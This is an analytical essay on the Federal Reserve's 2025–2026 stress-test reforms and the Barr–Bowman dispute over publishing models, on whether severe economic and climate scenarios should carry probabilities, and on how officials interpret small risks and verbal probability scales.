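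In 2011 the Fed made the test part of an annual review of banks' capital plans. The Fed could stop a bank from paying out money to shareholders if its test results were bad or if the Fed judged its planning to be poor. Banks complained that the judgements about planning were subjective and hard to predict. In 2020 the Fed gave up its power to object to the quality of a bank's planning and introduced the stress capital buffer, which made the consequences of the test more mechanical.

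That concession gave the banks a new argument. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before adopting it. Once the test fed directly into a binding requirement, banks could argue that the models and scenarios were in effect part of the regulation. In December 2024 their trade associations sued the Fed, demanding that it publish both in draft. Hintze (2026) summarizes their complaint: the models were opaque and produced volatile, sometimes unjust results.

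The complaint about volatility had some basis. The banks' combined capital ratio fell by 3.6 percentage points in the 2018 test, 2.5 in 2023 and 2.8 in 2024, according to *US banks' performance in latest DFAST worst in six years*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net. In 2025 it fell by only 1.8. RegReport's *Fed's 2025 Stress Test Shows Banks Well Positioned to Withstand Severe Recession* (2025) notes that the Fed attributed part of this improvement to unintended volatility in its models. Some of the change in the results therefore did not reflect a change in the banks' safety.

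Without waiting for a judgment, the Fed announced in December 2024 that it would seek comment on its models. Barr describes the announcement as a response to the lawsuit, made partly in anticipation of it. In April 2025 the Fed proposed to average each bank's results over two years. In October it published the models, along with changes to them, and proposed to take comments every year. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) sets out the proposed calendar: draft scenarios by October 15, at least 30 days for comments, final scenarios by February 15, and full documentation of the models by May 15.

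The old models were out for comment and the new ones were not ready, so in February 2026 the Fed froze every bank's buffer until 2027 and ran the 2026 test without using it to set requirements. Barr voted against this and objected in his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that the Fed was leaving buffers at outdated levels instead of basing them on the banks' latest risks.

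*DFAST 2026* (2026), another Risk.net analysis, compared the June results with each bank's previous test. Of the 30 banks with comparable figures, 23 lost less capital than before. The freeze denied 16 banks a possible cut in their requirements, but it spared First Citizens an increase.

The Fed adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one, with Barr voting against, as Campbell reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). Bao Yilong's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the rules as largely the same as the proposals. The Fed must ask for public comment every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028, the Fed will average the two most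 recent results of each bank that takes the test in consecutive years. It chose 2028 so that both results in the first average will come from models that have been through public comment.

### What averaging does

The Fed expects the new rules to reduce the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about 50%, which is roughly what averaging two successive test results should do. If a bank's ratio falls by A, B and C points in three successive tests, the average changes from (A + B)/2 to (B + C)/2, a difference of (C − A)/2. Without averaging, the latest change would be C − B. If the results vary randomly, C differs from A by about as much as it differs from B, so averaging roughly halves the typical change.

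As a rough illustration, the ratio for all banks combined fell by 2.8 points in the 2024 test and 1.8 points in the 2025 test, a difference of 1 point. The two-year average of the fall would have changed by only 0.35 points, from 2.65 to 2.3.

However, averaging smooths real changes as much as noise. If a bank moves into much riskier lending, its next test counts for only half of the requirement, and the test from the earlier, safer year counts for the other half. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) also objects that averaging reduces the volatility of requirements without making banks less fragile.

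The Fed could also have averaged the results while keeping its models confidential, so the wish for steadier requirements is a weak argument for disclosure.

### Bowman's case for openness

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as head of supervision, led the changes. In a speech in London shortly before the vote, reported in Eastmoney's *美联储负责监管的副主席鲍曼* (2026), she said they would increase public accountability, make the models more reliable and accurate, and reduce volatility.

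Her best argument is accountability. If the Fed orders a bank to hold another $3 billion of capital because of an equation the bank can't see, the bank has no real way to show that the order is mistaken. It can't check whether the Fed has misclassified its loans or applied an average loss rate to an unusual business. Few regulators would accept a tax bill calculated by a secret formula, and a capital requirement can cost a bank far more.

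On accuracy, she argues that outsiders may notice errors that the Fed's staff have missed, because banks know their own loans well and academics know the statistical methods. The Fed's admission about the 2025 results shows that there were errors to find. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, which represent the industry, add that banks can plan their capital more carefully when they know how the Fed will calculate it.

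Barr replies that the models were never as secret as critics suggest. The Fed already described its methods every year and phased in major changes over two years. He thinks the banks were asking for the exam questions in advance. But if banks already knew most of what they needed, publishing the models in full should increase gaming less than he fears and improve accuracy less than Bowman hopes.

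### Barr's case against it

Barr mainly worries that banks will change their portfolios to suit the model without becoming safer. Suppose the published model assigns a loss rate of 3% to a certain kind of loan, while a bank's own analysts expect 5% in a recession. If the bank moves $10 billion into these loans from loans that both the model and the analysts put at 5%, its projected losses fall by $200 million, but the losses its analysts expect stay the same. Because every bank can read the same model, many may crowd into the same loans, and an error that once affected a few banks could then threaten the whole system.

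In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's stress test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, but they reduced some banks' projected losses in the test by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the contracts would soon have expired, and replacing them would have become extremely expensive.

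This is good evidence that banks respond to the test, but weaker evidence about disclosure, since they responded without seeing the full models. Supervisors also noticed the problem and eventually dealt with it, and they could do so again. The new requirement that banks face two market shocks may make this trick harder, because a hedge against one shock may be of little use against the other.

Barr also expects the comments to push in one direction, which he calls a one-way ratchet. Banks have reason to point out where the model overstates their losses, but not where it understates them. Even if the Fed accepts only well-founded complaints, the corrections together will make the model too lenient, because nobody has a reason to pay lawyers and economists to find the errors that favour the banks.

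Barr also fears that the models will stagnate, because staff will have to publish major changes, wait for comments and answer them before they can respond to a new kind of loan. He points to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed mortgage companies that collapsed in 2008. Their official stress test had become formulaic and failed to capture the growing risks. He expects banks to let their own risk management decline in a similar way, and to hold less capital above the requirement once they can predict it.

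Along with the disclosure proposal, the Fed proposed new models for loan losses, trading losses and operational losses such as fraud and lawsuits. Barr said that using these models in the 2024 or 2025 test would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, equivalent to roughly $115 billion of capital.

Banks could pay out less than $115 billion, because the 2.5% floor would absorb part of the leniency, as in the worked example. The figure also leaves out a fourth new model, for income, which the Fed expected to offset most of the difference. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the income model relies partly on the industry's own estimates, which banks would have a reason to inflate. The Fed maintains that the final rules will not materially change overall capital. But on the day it adopted them, it opened a 60-day consultation on how to model income other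 than interest, so part of the expected offset was still unsettled.

Barr would rather cut the link between the test and the buffer. The Fed would set buffers by an ordinary regulation, high enough to keep total capital the same, and would use the test to look for weaknesses. The legal case for publishing the models would then disappear, and staff could run several strange scenarios a year without changing any bank's capital requirement. Barr concedes that requirements would match each bank's risks less closely. Banks might also take the test less seriously if it had no automatic consequences.

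### What would settle the argument

Much of this dispute is about facts, and the Fed could collect most of them. Barr complains that the 2025 proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much. The Fed receives detailed data on banks' loans, and banks project their own losses, so its staff could check whether tested banks buy more of the assets for which the published model projects lower losses than the banks' own analysts do. Smaller banks outside the test would provide a comparison. If only the tested banks moved into these assets after October 2025, Barr would be right about gaming. Staff could also look for hedges that banks hold on December 31, the date the test uses for their positions, and drop soon afterwards.

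To detect a ratchet toward leniency, the Fed could run each new version of its models on the same past portfolios and scenarios and publish the change in projected capital. Five lenient revisions in a row would be hard to explain as corrections of random errors, though a single one would prove little. According to Barr, the Fed compared the proposed models with only the 2024 and 2025 tests, which is too short a record.

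Testing Bowman's claim about volatility requires a different calculation, one that separates the reasons a bank's result can change. Its loans may have changed, the scenario may have changed, or the Fed may have altered the model. Only the changes due to the model are clearly noise. The Fed's published breakdown for 2026 separates loan losses from interest income, but not these three causes. If the part due to the models shrinks after several rounds of comments, disclosure will have reduced a source of volatility that averaging alone could not.

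Accuracy is the hardest to judge. Staff can feed the actual path of the economy into a model and compare the projected losses with the real ones, but in most years this tests the model only in mild conditions. A severe recession would be a better test, but by then it would be too late to raise more capital cheaply. Bao reports that dividends and share buybacks after the 2026 test broke the record set in 2019. This fits Barr's prediction that banks will keep smaller cushions, but high profits could also explain it.

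For now, Bowman has the better argument about fairness and Barr the better one about incentives. The banks' past use of hedges shows that gaming is a real danger, while the gain in accuracy is still mostly unproven. Publishing a model also can't be undone, whereas the Fed can still publish one later if secrecy proves harmful.

The Bank of England has lightened its testing in a different way. CMS's *BoE*, a law firm's summary of the policy in force from 2025, reports that the Bank expects to run a full capital test only every other year. It ran one in 2025, so 2026 is a year for lighter work, such as desk-based exercises that its staff can run without putting every bank through the full process. The Bank also runs exploratory exercises on emerging risks that have little to do with the cycle of boom and recession, and Barr wants the Fed to do more of something similar. Testing every two years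 means capital requirements can jump less often, but a bank has longer to take on new risks before the next full test.

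## Should a severe scenario carry a probability?

The Federal Reserve does not need to assign a probability to its hypothetical recession, because its formula produces the same capital requirement whatever the odds. Most people who read a severe scenario have no such formula. A minister who learns that a flood or a broken trade agreement could cost billions must decide how much to spend on avoiding it, which depends on how likely it is. Scientists and economists have argued since at least 2001 about whether scenario writers should state probabilities.

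### The case for stating the odds

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions for the twenty-first century. It argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them and that the full range described the uncertainty best, according to *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004). The climatologist Stephen Schneider disagreed, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Nature, 2001) that the world must assess how likely global warming is before it can combat it.

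One reason to give a severe scenario a probability is that a description, however vivid, isn't enough to work out whether preparing for it is worth the cost. Suppose a coastal town can build a sea wall for £10 million, and a severe flood would otherwise do £200 million of damage. If the chance of such a flood during the wall's life is 1%, the wall saves £2 million on average, much less than it costs, but if the chance is 20%, it saves £40 million, four times its cost.

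The other part concerns what readers do when experts give no probabilities. Advocates of publishing them warned that decision-makers would make up their own to suit their politics. Researchers do something similar. The IPCC's previous set, from 1992, had six scenarios and came with advice to use them all. But according to *Scenarios* (2022), a history of the IPCC's work on scenarios, users often picked a single high-emission scenario as their baseline, as many later did with RCP8.5. Choosing one scenario out of six amounts to a judgement about likelihood, but users don't have to defend that judgement because they never state it.

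### The case for leaving them out

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the 40 scenarios, replied in *Nature* two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

Hydrologists can estimate the probability of a flood from a century of river records, but researchers have no comparable record for estimating how likely governments are to tax carbon this century. Emissions depend on choices that people have yet to make, partly in response, perhaps, to the projections themselves. Researchers can still produce a number, for example by counting how often a result appears across different emission models, or by feeding experts' guesses into one model. Lempert and colleagues think it might be imprudent to base policy on such numbers, because the twenty-first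 century may differ from the twentieth as much as the twentieth did from the nineteenth.

The economist Charles Manski calls the general fault "incredible certitude". Analysts reach an exact conclusion by adding assumptions they cannot support, and readers see only the conclusion. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress a single figure for what a bill will cost over ten years. He would prefer a range that follows from defensible assumptions, even if it is uncomfortably wide. By this standard, giving a 7% chance of disaster based on a show of hands among experts is worse than admitting ignorance, because the figure looks like a measurement.

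Lempert and colleagues also doubt that expert odds would displace political ones. They argue that decision-makers find expert probabilities most credible when the numbers fit their own values and priorities. This is probably true, but a minister can just as easily pick a convenient scenario that has no odds attached. A published probability at least gives opponents a number to dispute. Checking it afterwards is harder, because a single flood doesn't prove a 5% estimate wrong. But a body that issues hundreds of estimates can compare them with how often the events occur.

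The two sides in the Nature exchange disagree less than they appear to. Researchers can estimate probabilities for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases by comparing a climate model with temperatures since 1856, and Lempert and colleagues accept that such probabilities are valuable. The two sides disagree about whether to assign probabilities to future choices, such as how much coal people will burn.

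### Planning without agreed odds

Lempert and colleagues describe climate policy as a case of deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities to put into it, or the values to use in ranking the results. Analysts usually estimate probabilities before they rank policies, but Lempert and colleagues would reverse that order under deep uncertainty.

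Analysts simulate each available policy in many plausible futures. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in nearly all of them, even if it is the best in none. They then study the futures in which that policy fails and search for cheap ways to hedge against them. Finally, they calculate how likely those futures would have to be for another policy to be the better choice.

For the sea wall, this last step gives 5%, because £10 million is 5% of £200 million. Two councillors who put the chance of a flood at 10% and 30% can both vote for the wall without settling their disagreement. If one of them instead puts it at 2%, they will disagree about the wall, but they can focus on whether the chance is above 5%. In a 2002 climate study by Lempert and Schlesinger, the choice of strategy depended mainly on the likelihood of drastic damage and of a highly variable climate, and depended little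 on the other uncertainties they considered.

The weak point is that analysts must choose which futures to include. Including a flood too large for any wall to hold makes every policy look fragile, while excluding it in effect sets its probability to zero. Lempert and colleagues concede that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, which they think is probably more useful where science can define the problem rigorously or where there are few opportunities to hedge.

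### The Brexit scenarios of 2018

In November 2018, as Parliament prepared to vote on the terms for leaving the European Union, the Bank of England published several severe scenarios without odds. A parliamentary committee had asked for the analysis. The Bank of England's *EU withdrawal scenarios and monetary and financial stability* (2018) described its contents as "scenarios not forecasts". The main figures were:

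| Scenario | GDP at end of 2023, compared with the path expected before the referendum | GDP at end of 2023, compared with the Bank's latest forecast | Peak unemployment | Peak inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trade partnership (two versions) | 1¼% to 3¾% lower | 1¾% higher to ¾% lower | 4% | 2¼% |
| "Disruptive" exit with no deal | 7¾% lower | 4¾% lower | 5¾% | 4¼% |
| "Disorderly" exit with no deal | 10½% lower | 7¾% lower | 7½% | 6½% |

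In the disorderly scenario, Britain would lose its existing trade arrangements with countries outside the EU, its ports would fail to cope with customs checks, and investors would demand a much higher return for holding British assets. The Bank wanted to know whether the banks could survive all of this at once. It concluded that they could, because they had just passed a stress test with a significantly harsher economic scenario. It didn't need a probability for this, because the answer would have been the same whether the scenario had a 1% or a 50% chance of happening.

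Members of Parliament were making a different decision, and the odds mattered a great deal to them. The press did not supply those odds, and some reporters turned the scenario into a forecast. Maguire (2018), in the New Statesman article *Be afraid*, called the no-deal scenarios the bleakest of the Bank's "forecasts". Bloomberg's *Brexit Bulletin* said the Bank was "predicting" a decline similar to the government's worst case of 10.7%, in a third of the time. Bloomberg also mistook a shortfall for a fall, since the Bank's 10½% was measured against a rising path for GDP. Chu (2018) reported in The Independent that GDP itself fell by 8% in the scenario, with interest rates at 5.5% and house prices down by a third, and made clear that this was a worst case.

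Andrew Sentance, who used to help set interest rates at the Bank, accused it of damaging its credibility by giving such prominence to extreme scenarios. According to European Interest, citing Reuters, the Bank's governor, Mark Carney, replied that the outcome was "not likely". That phrase implies a probability, but one reader might take it to mean 40% and another 2%.

This episode supports Schneider's view of what readers do, but it also shows that acting on that view would have been hard. The chance of a disorderly exit depended largely on how a few hundred politicians would vote. The Bank had no special knowledge of that, and both camps would have used its number against each other. It could instead have estimated the chance that, if Britain left without a deal, things would go wrong with ports, trade deals and investors all at once. No advanced economy had ever left so deep a trade agreement,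 so the estimate would have relied heavily on judgement. Even so, a rough range would have been more useful to Parliament than none, because a case that needs several misfortunes at once is less likely than any one of them. Britain left in January 2020 with an agreement and a transition period, so the scenario was never tested.

### Fan charts and growth-at-risk

The Bank already had a way to publish probabilities, the fan chart, which it introduced in 1996. The chart shows the most likely path of inflation at the centre of shaded bands that widen into the future, each covering a stated share of the possible outcomes. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Bank set the bands from past forecast errors and its own judgement, and later drew fan charts for GDP growth and unemployment. A fan chart for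 GDP growth can show the chance of a deep recession, but not what would cause it.

If the fan's width depends only on past errors, it also reacts slowly to new dangers. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York developed growth-at-risk, which uses current financial conditions. An ordinary regression estimates how average growth changes when, for example, credit becomes more expensive. Growth-at-risk makes a separate estimate for each part of the distribution, including the 5th percentile, the rate below which growth falls one time in twenty.

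Financial trouble lowers the bad outcomes for growth much more than the good ones. Suppose that in calm markets there is a 5% chance of growth below zero and a 5% chance of growth above 4%, and that after a panic those two thresholds move to −4% and 3.5%. The average would fall by much less than the 5th percentile, so an official who watched only the average would miss most of the danger.

American forecasts from December 2007, when a severe recession began, show the value of watching credit markets. On a common measure calculated by Adrian and colleagues, the New York Fed's staff saw a 25% chance that GDP would shrink over the coming year, while professional forecasters surveyed at the time saw a 7% chance. The staff relied on judgement because growth-at-risk did not yet exist, but they watched the same signals that it uses.

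### Bernanke's advice and what the Bank does now

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it drop its fan charts and regularly publish alternative scenarios instead. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* quotes the review's criticism that the charts have "weak conceptual foundations" and receive little attention from the public. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of the review's recommendations.

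A scenario can show how the Bank would set interest rates if oil prices doubled. City AM's *Bank of England commits to 'once in a generation' reform* reports that Bernanke valued scenarios partly for explaining such choices. That is a good reason to publish scenarios, but it only weakly supports leaving out their probabilities. Private forecasting firms often attach weights to their scenarios because clients want a single risk-adjusted figure.

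The Bank of England began to publish scenarios regularly in November 2025. After war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, its April 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* presented three scenarios and treated none as central. In the worst, oil peaks at $130 a barrel and inflation at over 6%. The Bank indicated how likely this scenario was only by noting that its assumed energy prices in the first year lie in the upper tail of the range implied by financial options, whose prices reflect what traders will pay to insure against large price moves.

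By November 2026 the Bank of England had returned to a central projection, in which inflation reaches about 5% by the middle of 2027. Its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) adds one scenario with higher energy prices and another with weaker demand, but the overview does not give a probability for either. The Bank still publishes its fan charts in a public databank, but now bases them only on past forecast errors.

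### Fitting weights to scenarios

Adrian and colleagues propose to connect the two kinds of publication. They start with a reference distribution that already has probabilities, such as one from a growth-at-risk model, and look for the mixture of scenarios that comes closest to reproducing it.

Suppose there are only two scenarios. In the ordinary one, the chance that growth falls below −2% is 2%. In the severe one, it is 60%. The reference puts the chance at 10%. If the severe scenario has weight w, the mixture matches the reference when:

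0.60 × w + 0.02 × (1 − w) = 0.10

This gives w = 0.08/0.58, or about 14%. The weight is larger than the 10% chance of very low growth because the severe scenario does not always produce it.

The real method matches the whole distribution instead of one threshold. It gives each scenario its own spread of outcomes, adds up the weighted spreads, and searches for the weights that make the total hardest to tell apart from the reference. No scenario may receive more weight than the baseline, which is the staff's central projection. Adrian and colleagues applied this to scenarios that Fed staff had written in 2007 and 2018, each time with two references:

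| Scenario | Reference | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Credit crunch, December 2007 | New York Fed staff's judgement | 24% |
| Credit crunch, December 2007 | Survey of professional forecasters | 1% |
| Financial recession, December 2018 | New York Fed's statistical model | 7% |
| Financial recession, December 2018 | Federal Reserve Board's statistical model | 0.3% |

The method is most convincing as a test for missing scenarios. The best mixture overlapped with the New York Fed's reference by 96% in 2018, but by only 69% in 2007, because even the credit crunch scenario was mild, with growth of −0.4%. The staff had built all their 2007 scenarios with a model that lacked bank runs and fire sales. Had they been able to do this calculation at the time, they would have seen that they needed a harsher scenario.

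A gap can also be filled mechanically, by adding a catch-all "backstop" scenario that covers a wide range of outcomes but has no story behind it. The same four economists try this in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025). A Bank of England team has also tested the April 2026 scenarios, and found that at a three-year horizon they captured about 87% of the inflation risk in a survey of businesses.

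### How far to trust the weights

The table shows how much the weights depend on the reference. In the two-scenario case, a reference chance of 5% instead of 10% would cut the severe scenario's weight from 14% to 5%, and a chance of 20% would raise it to 31%. Adrian and colleagues recommend publishing the weights under every credible reference. This is honest, but a range of 0.3% to 7% would not settle whether to build a sea wall that breaks even at a probability of 5%.

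The weight also depends on how bad the authors make the severe scenario. If they soften it to give a 30% chance of growth below −2%, its weight doubles to 29%, although the reference risk is still 10%. A weight therefore can't be interpreted without a description of how bad the scenario is. The cap on weights also affects the results. In the 2007 exercise with the New York Fed's reference, the credit crunch, the baseline and two optimistic scenarios all received the same weight, 23.8%, which suggests that the cap limited some of them.

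A more basic problem is that a distribution of growth does not identify causes. A 10% chance of a deep recession could come from a banking panic, a war or an epidemic. If a banking panic is the only severe scenario considered, it receives the weight of all three. Matching more variables helps separate the causes, but it can change the weights a lot. When Adrian and colleagues matched inflation as well as growth in 2018, the weight on a foreign slowdown rose from 17% to 38%, while the weight on a scenario in which spending reacts strongly to interest rates fell from 13% to 3%.

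For these reasons Adrian and colleagues warn that the weights are not generally probabilities. They become probabilities only if one model generates both the reference and the scenarios, and the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping. The 14% would then be the severe scenario's probability under that model. Real sets of scenarios rarely meet these conditions, because people choose scenarios to illustrate particular worries.

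The method also needs a reliable reference to match. Economists can build one for an ordinary recession because they have decades of data on credit and growth. During the Covid-19 pandemic, however, Fed staff suspended one of their charts of economic risk because they judged its distributions unreliable. The Bank of England could have used a growth-at-risk model to get a number for Brexit in 2018, but that number would have been based on past financial crises, not on countries that had left a trading bloc.

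## How do officials read a small probability of disaster?

A council that receives a probability with its severe scenario still has to decide whether the number is large enough to act on. The sea wall was worth building if the chance of a severe flood was above 5%, and the same reasoning gives a general rule. Protection costs C whether or not the disaster comes. Without it, the expected loss is p × L, where p is the probability of the disaster and L is the loss that protection would avoid. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when:

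p > C/L

Suppose a port city can hire pumps and crews for £10 million a year, and that they would reduce the damage from a severe flood by £500 million. Hiring them is worthwhile if the yearly risk of such a flood is above 10/500, or 2%. At a risk of 3%, the city would spend £10 million a year to prevent an average of £15 million in damage. If the pumps prevented only half as much damage, the threshold would double to 4% and they would no longer be worth the money. This rule gives every pound of loss equal weight, so a city that could not afford to rebuild has good reason to act below 2%.

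Following the rule often looks foolish afterwards. At a yearly risk of 3%, the chance that ten years pass without a flood is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. In that case, the city will have spent £100 million without preventing any damage. If a new mayor cancels the contract, there is a 97% chance that no flood comes in the first year and the mayor appears to have saved £10 million. Voters can see the bill but not the probability, and repeated alarms without a flood may also make them less willing to listen to later warnings.

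Misreading the risk does the most harm when it puts the official's estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. An official who reads a 3% risk as 1% will cancel the pumps, which costs the city £5 million a year on average. One who reads a 0.1% risk as 30% will keep them and waste an average of £9.5 million a year. Reading 3% as 30% does not change this decision, but it may draw money away from other dangers.

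### Words for small odds

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility" that year. A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, what the phrase meant. Kent said about 65%, which was much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they hadn't noticed when they chose the phrase. He told the story in "Words of Estimative Probability", which Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* calls a classic essay.

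Kent proposed a fixed scale, on which "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take five points, and "probably not" meant about 30%, give or take ten. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, point out that the scale was not based on research into how people understand the words and that it had gaps. An event with a 15% chance fell between these two phrases, and one with a 1% chance had no phrase.

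Intelligence services later wrote their own scales. When Ho and colleagues compared an American scale with a British one, they found that the two disagreed on every phrase. "Unlikely" meant 20% to 45% in Washington and 15% to 20% in London. The British scale has changed since, but allies still use some of the same words differently. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, compared the midpoints of three current scales with how 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets read the phrases:

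| Phrase | British scale | US scale | NATO scale | Median Dutch reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 2.5% | 2.5% | – | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 15% | – | 5% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 30% | 32.5% | 25% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 45% | – | – | 60% |
| Likely | 65% | 67.5% | 75% | 70% |
| Highly likely | 85% | – | 95% | 85% |

The participants saw a chart that linked 12 people to an insurgent group, with a phrase on each link, and marked how likely each person was to be a member. Their readings of "remote chance" ran from 5% to 65%, and the median was higher than for "highly unlikely", though the British scale puts "remote chance" well below "highly unlikely". The sample was small, and English was not the participants' first language, but nor is it the first language of many people who read NATO's reports. Dhami and colleagues also tried showing probability by the darkness or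 thickness of the links, and neither worked better than words.

Even a reader who knows the scale by heart can't use it to apply the cost-loss rule to a rare disaster. The British "remote chance" covers risks of up to about 5%, so it describes both a 1% flood risk and a 4% flood risk, which fall on opposite sides of the port city's 2% threshold.

### The IPCC's scale and the public

The IPCC also attaches words to probabilities. "Very unlikely" means less than 10%, "unlikely" less than 33%, and "very likely" more than 90%. The psychologist David Budescu has spent years testing whether readers understand these phrases. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), participants read sentences from an IPCC report and gave a probability for each phrase. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global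 Warming* (2014), the participants were students and other members of one university community, but a representative sample of Americans later gave similar results.

Budescu and his colleagues then repeated the test with more than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries and 17 languages. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Mother Jones puts the public's average reading of "very unlikely" at 41%, whereas the IPCC uses the phrase for probabilities below 10%.

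The surrounding sentence seems to cause part of the problem. When Ho and colleagues asked Americans about the phrases on their own, the answers implied a range of 0% to 15% for "very unlikely", which is close to what the IPCC intends. In one sentence, the IPCC states that natural variability is "very unlikely" to have caused the climate changes of at least seven centuries. Some people reading that sentence may lose track of what is unlikely, and others may answer with their own opinion about the climate.

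Giving readers the official scale helps little. Only 27% of British participants' best estimates and 25% of Australших participants' fell within the IPCC's ranges, even though both groups had the table in front of them. Ho and colleagues built new ranges from the way Americans used the probability words, but even these captured only 41% to 50% of the estimates.

Putting the number in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", works better. In the international study, which tested members of the public, this doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. The Dutch results suggest that professionals make similar mistakes, but nobody tested the Dutch analysts on sentences with both words and numbers.

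### When officials get numbers

Many national security officials avoid numerical probabilities because they fear that such precision will bias decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, using experiments on national security professionals. They found that participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information first. That is sensible before a military raid that can wait, but a city that spends the flood season gathering information about whether to hire the pumps will go through the season without them.

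Numbers did make participants more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially those who were bad at estimating to begin with.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) measures this overconfidence on a much larger scale. It covers 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were studying at four defence colleges. They made over 60,000 estimates, such as the chance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. The pattern was similar when they answered with phrases such as "almost certain". 96% of the officials would have been more accurate if they had been less certain in every estimate.

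Most of the survey's questions were about current facts, not rare disasters, so the results don't mean that a flood officials put at 10% will come one year in three. They are still a good reason not to let a minister's feeling that "it won't happen" override a published estimate of 3%. The survey also measured quick intuitions, whereas a Canadian intelligence unit was, if anything, underconfident in the 1,514 written forecasts that other researchers checked. Overconfidence seems fairly easy to reduce, since two minutes of training lowered it significantly.

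Experiments on the public give some further support for publishing numbers. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, to test whether people trust a figure less when they learn that it is uncertain. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced it more.

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had students decide, night after night, whether to salt roads. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 17%. Students who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a forecast temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. The same cost-loss rule applies to the port city, but with a much lower threshold. A minister may also never see a severe flood, whereas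 the students could learn from one cold night to the next.

### How policymakers weigh new evidence

Officials usually have a view of a risk before they read a new study, so they must decide how much the study should change it. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied this with 400 people, most of them recruited at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations.

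Each participant assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme on school enrolment. They then saw invented results from two studies and assigned the probabilities again. The results were randomly better or worse than the participant had expected, and came with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none.

Under the standard rule for combining evidence, known as Bayesian updating, the weight k that a new result deserves is:

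k = (variance of the earlier belief)/(variance of the earlier belief + variance of the new result)

Suppose an official expects a gain of 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study reports a gain of 5. If the study's standard error is 1, k, the weight given to the study's result, is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the official should raise the estimate to 4.6. If the standard error is 4, k is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and the official should raise it only to 3.4. People who neglect variance adjust their estimates by similar amounts in both cases.

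Vivalt and Coville's participants changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad news. In one of the main comparisons, the weight they gave a study was 0.17 higher for good news, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the study and 1 means fully adopting its result. The evidence that they neglected variance is weaker. The effect was significant in only one of the three main regressions, although a separate estimate of the bias for the typical participant was clearly different from zero.

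Vivalt and Coville simulated the combined effect of the two biases on a typical participant who reads six studies. The participant expects a gain of 4.5 points instead of 4.1, a modest error, but is 95% sure that the truth lies within a range only 2.2 points wide, when it should be 3.2. If officials treat evidence about disasters in the same way, this false precision could do more harm than the optimism, because the disaster usually lies in the part of the range they have cut off.

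Government policymakers initially had higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, though they knew less about the programmes. Their biases were not significantly different from those of the other groups. Participants did take some account of uncertainty. In another part of the experiment, where they divided real money between programmes, those who saw wide confidence intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to the programme in question.

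Confidence intervals may be part of the problem. In a follow-up with 877 online workers, people offered about 24 tokens for a study with a 99% interval but only 22 for an equivalent study with a 95% interval, even though both intervals described the same evidence. The workers distinguished precise studies from imprecise ones better when they saw the sample size instead. Officials appear to understand sample sizes too, since Hjort, Moreira and colleagues found in *How Research Affects Policy* that municipal officials in Brazil valued larger studies more.

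These experiments concerned the benefits of public programmes. If the preference for good news also applies to disasters, an official will respond more to a study that lowers the estimated flood risk than to one that raises it. Vivalt and Coville did not test this.

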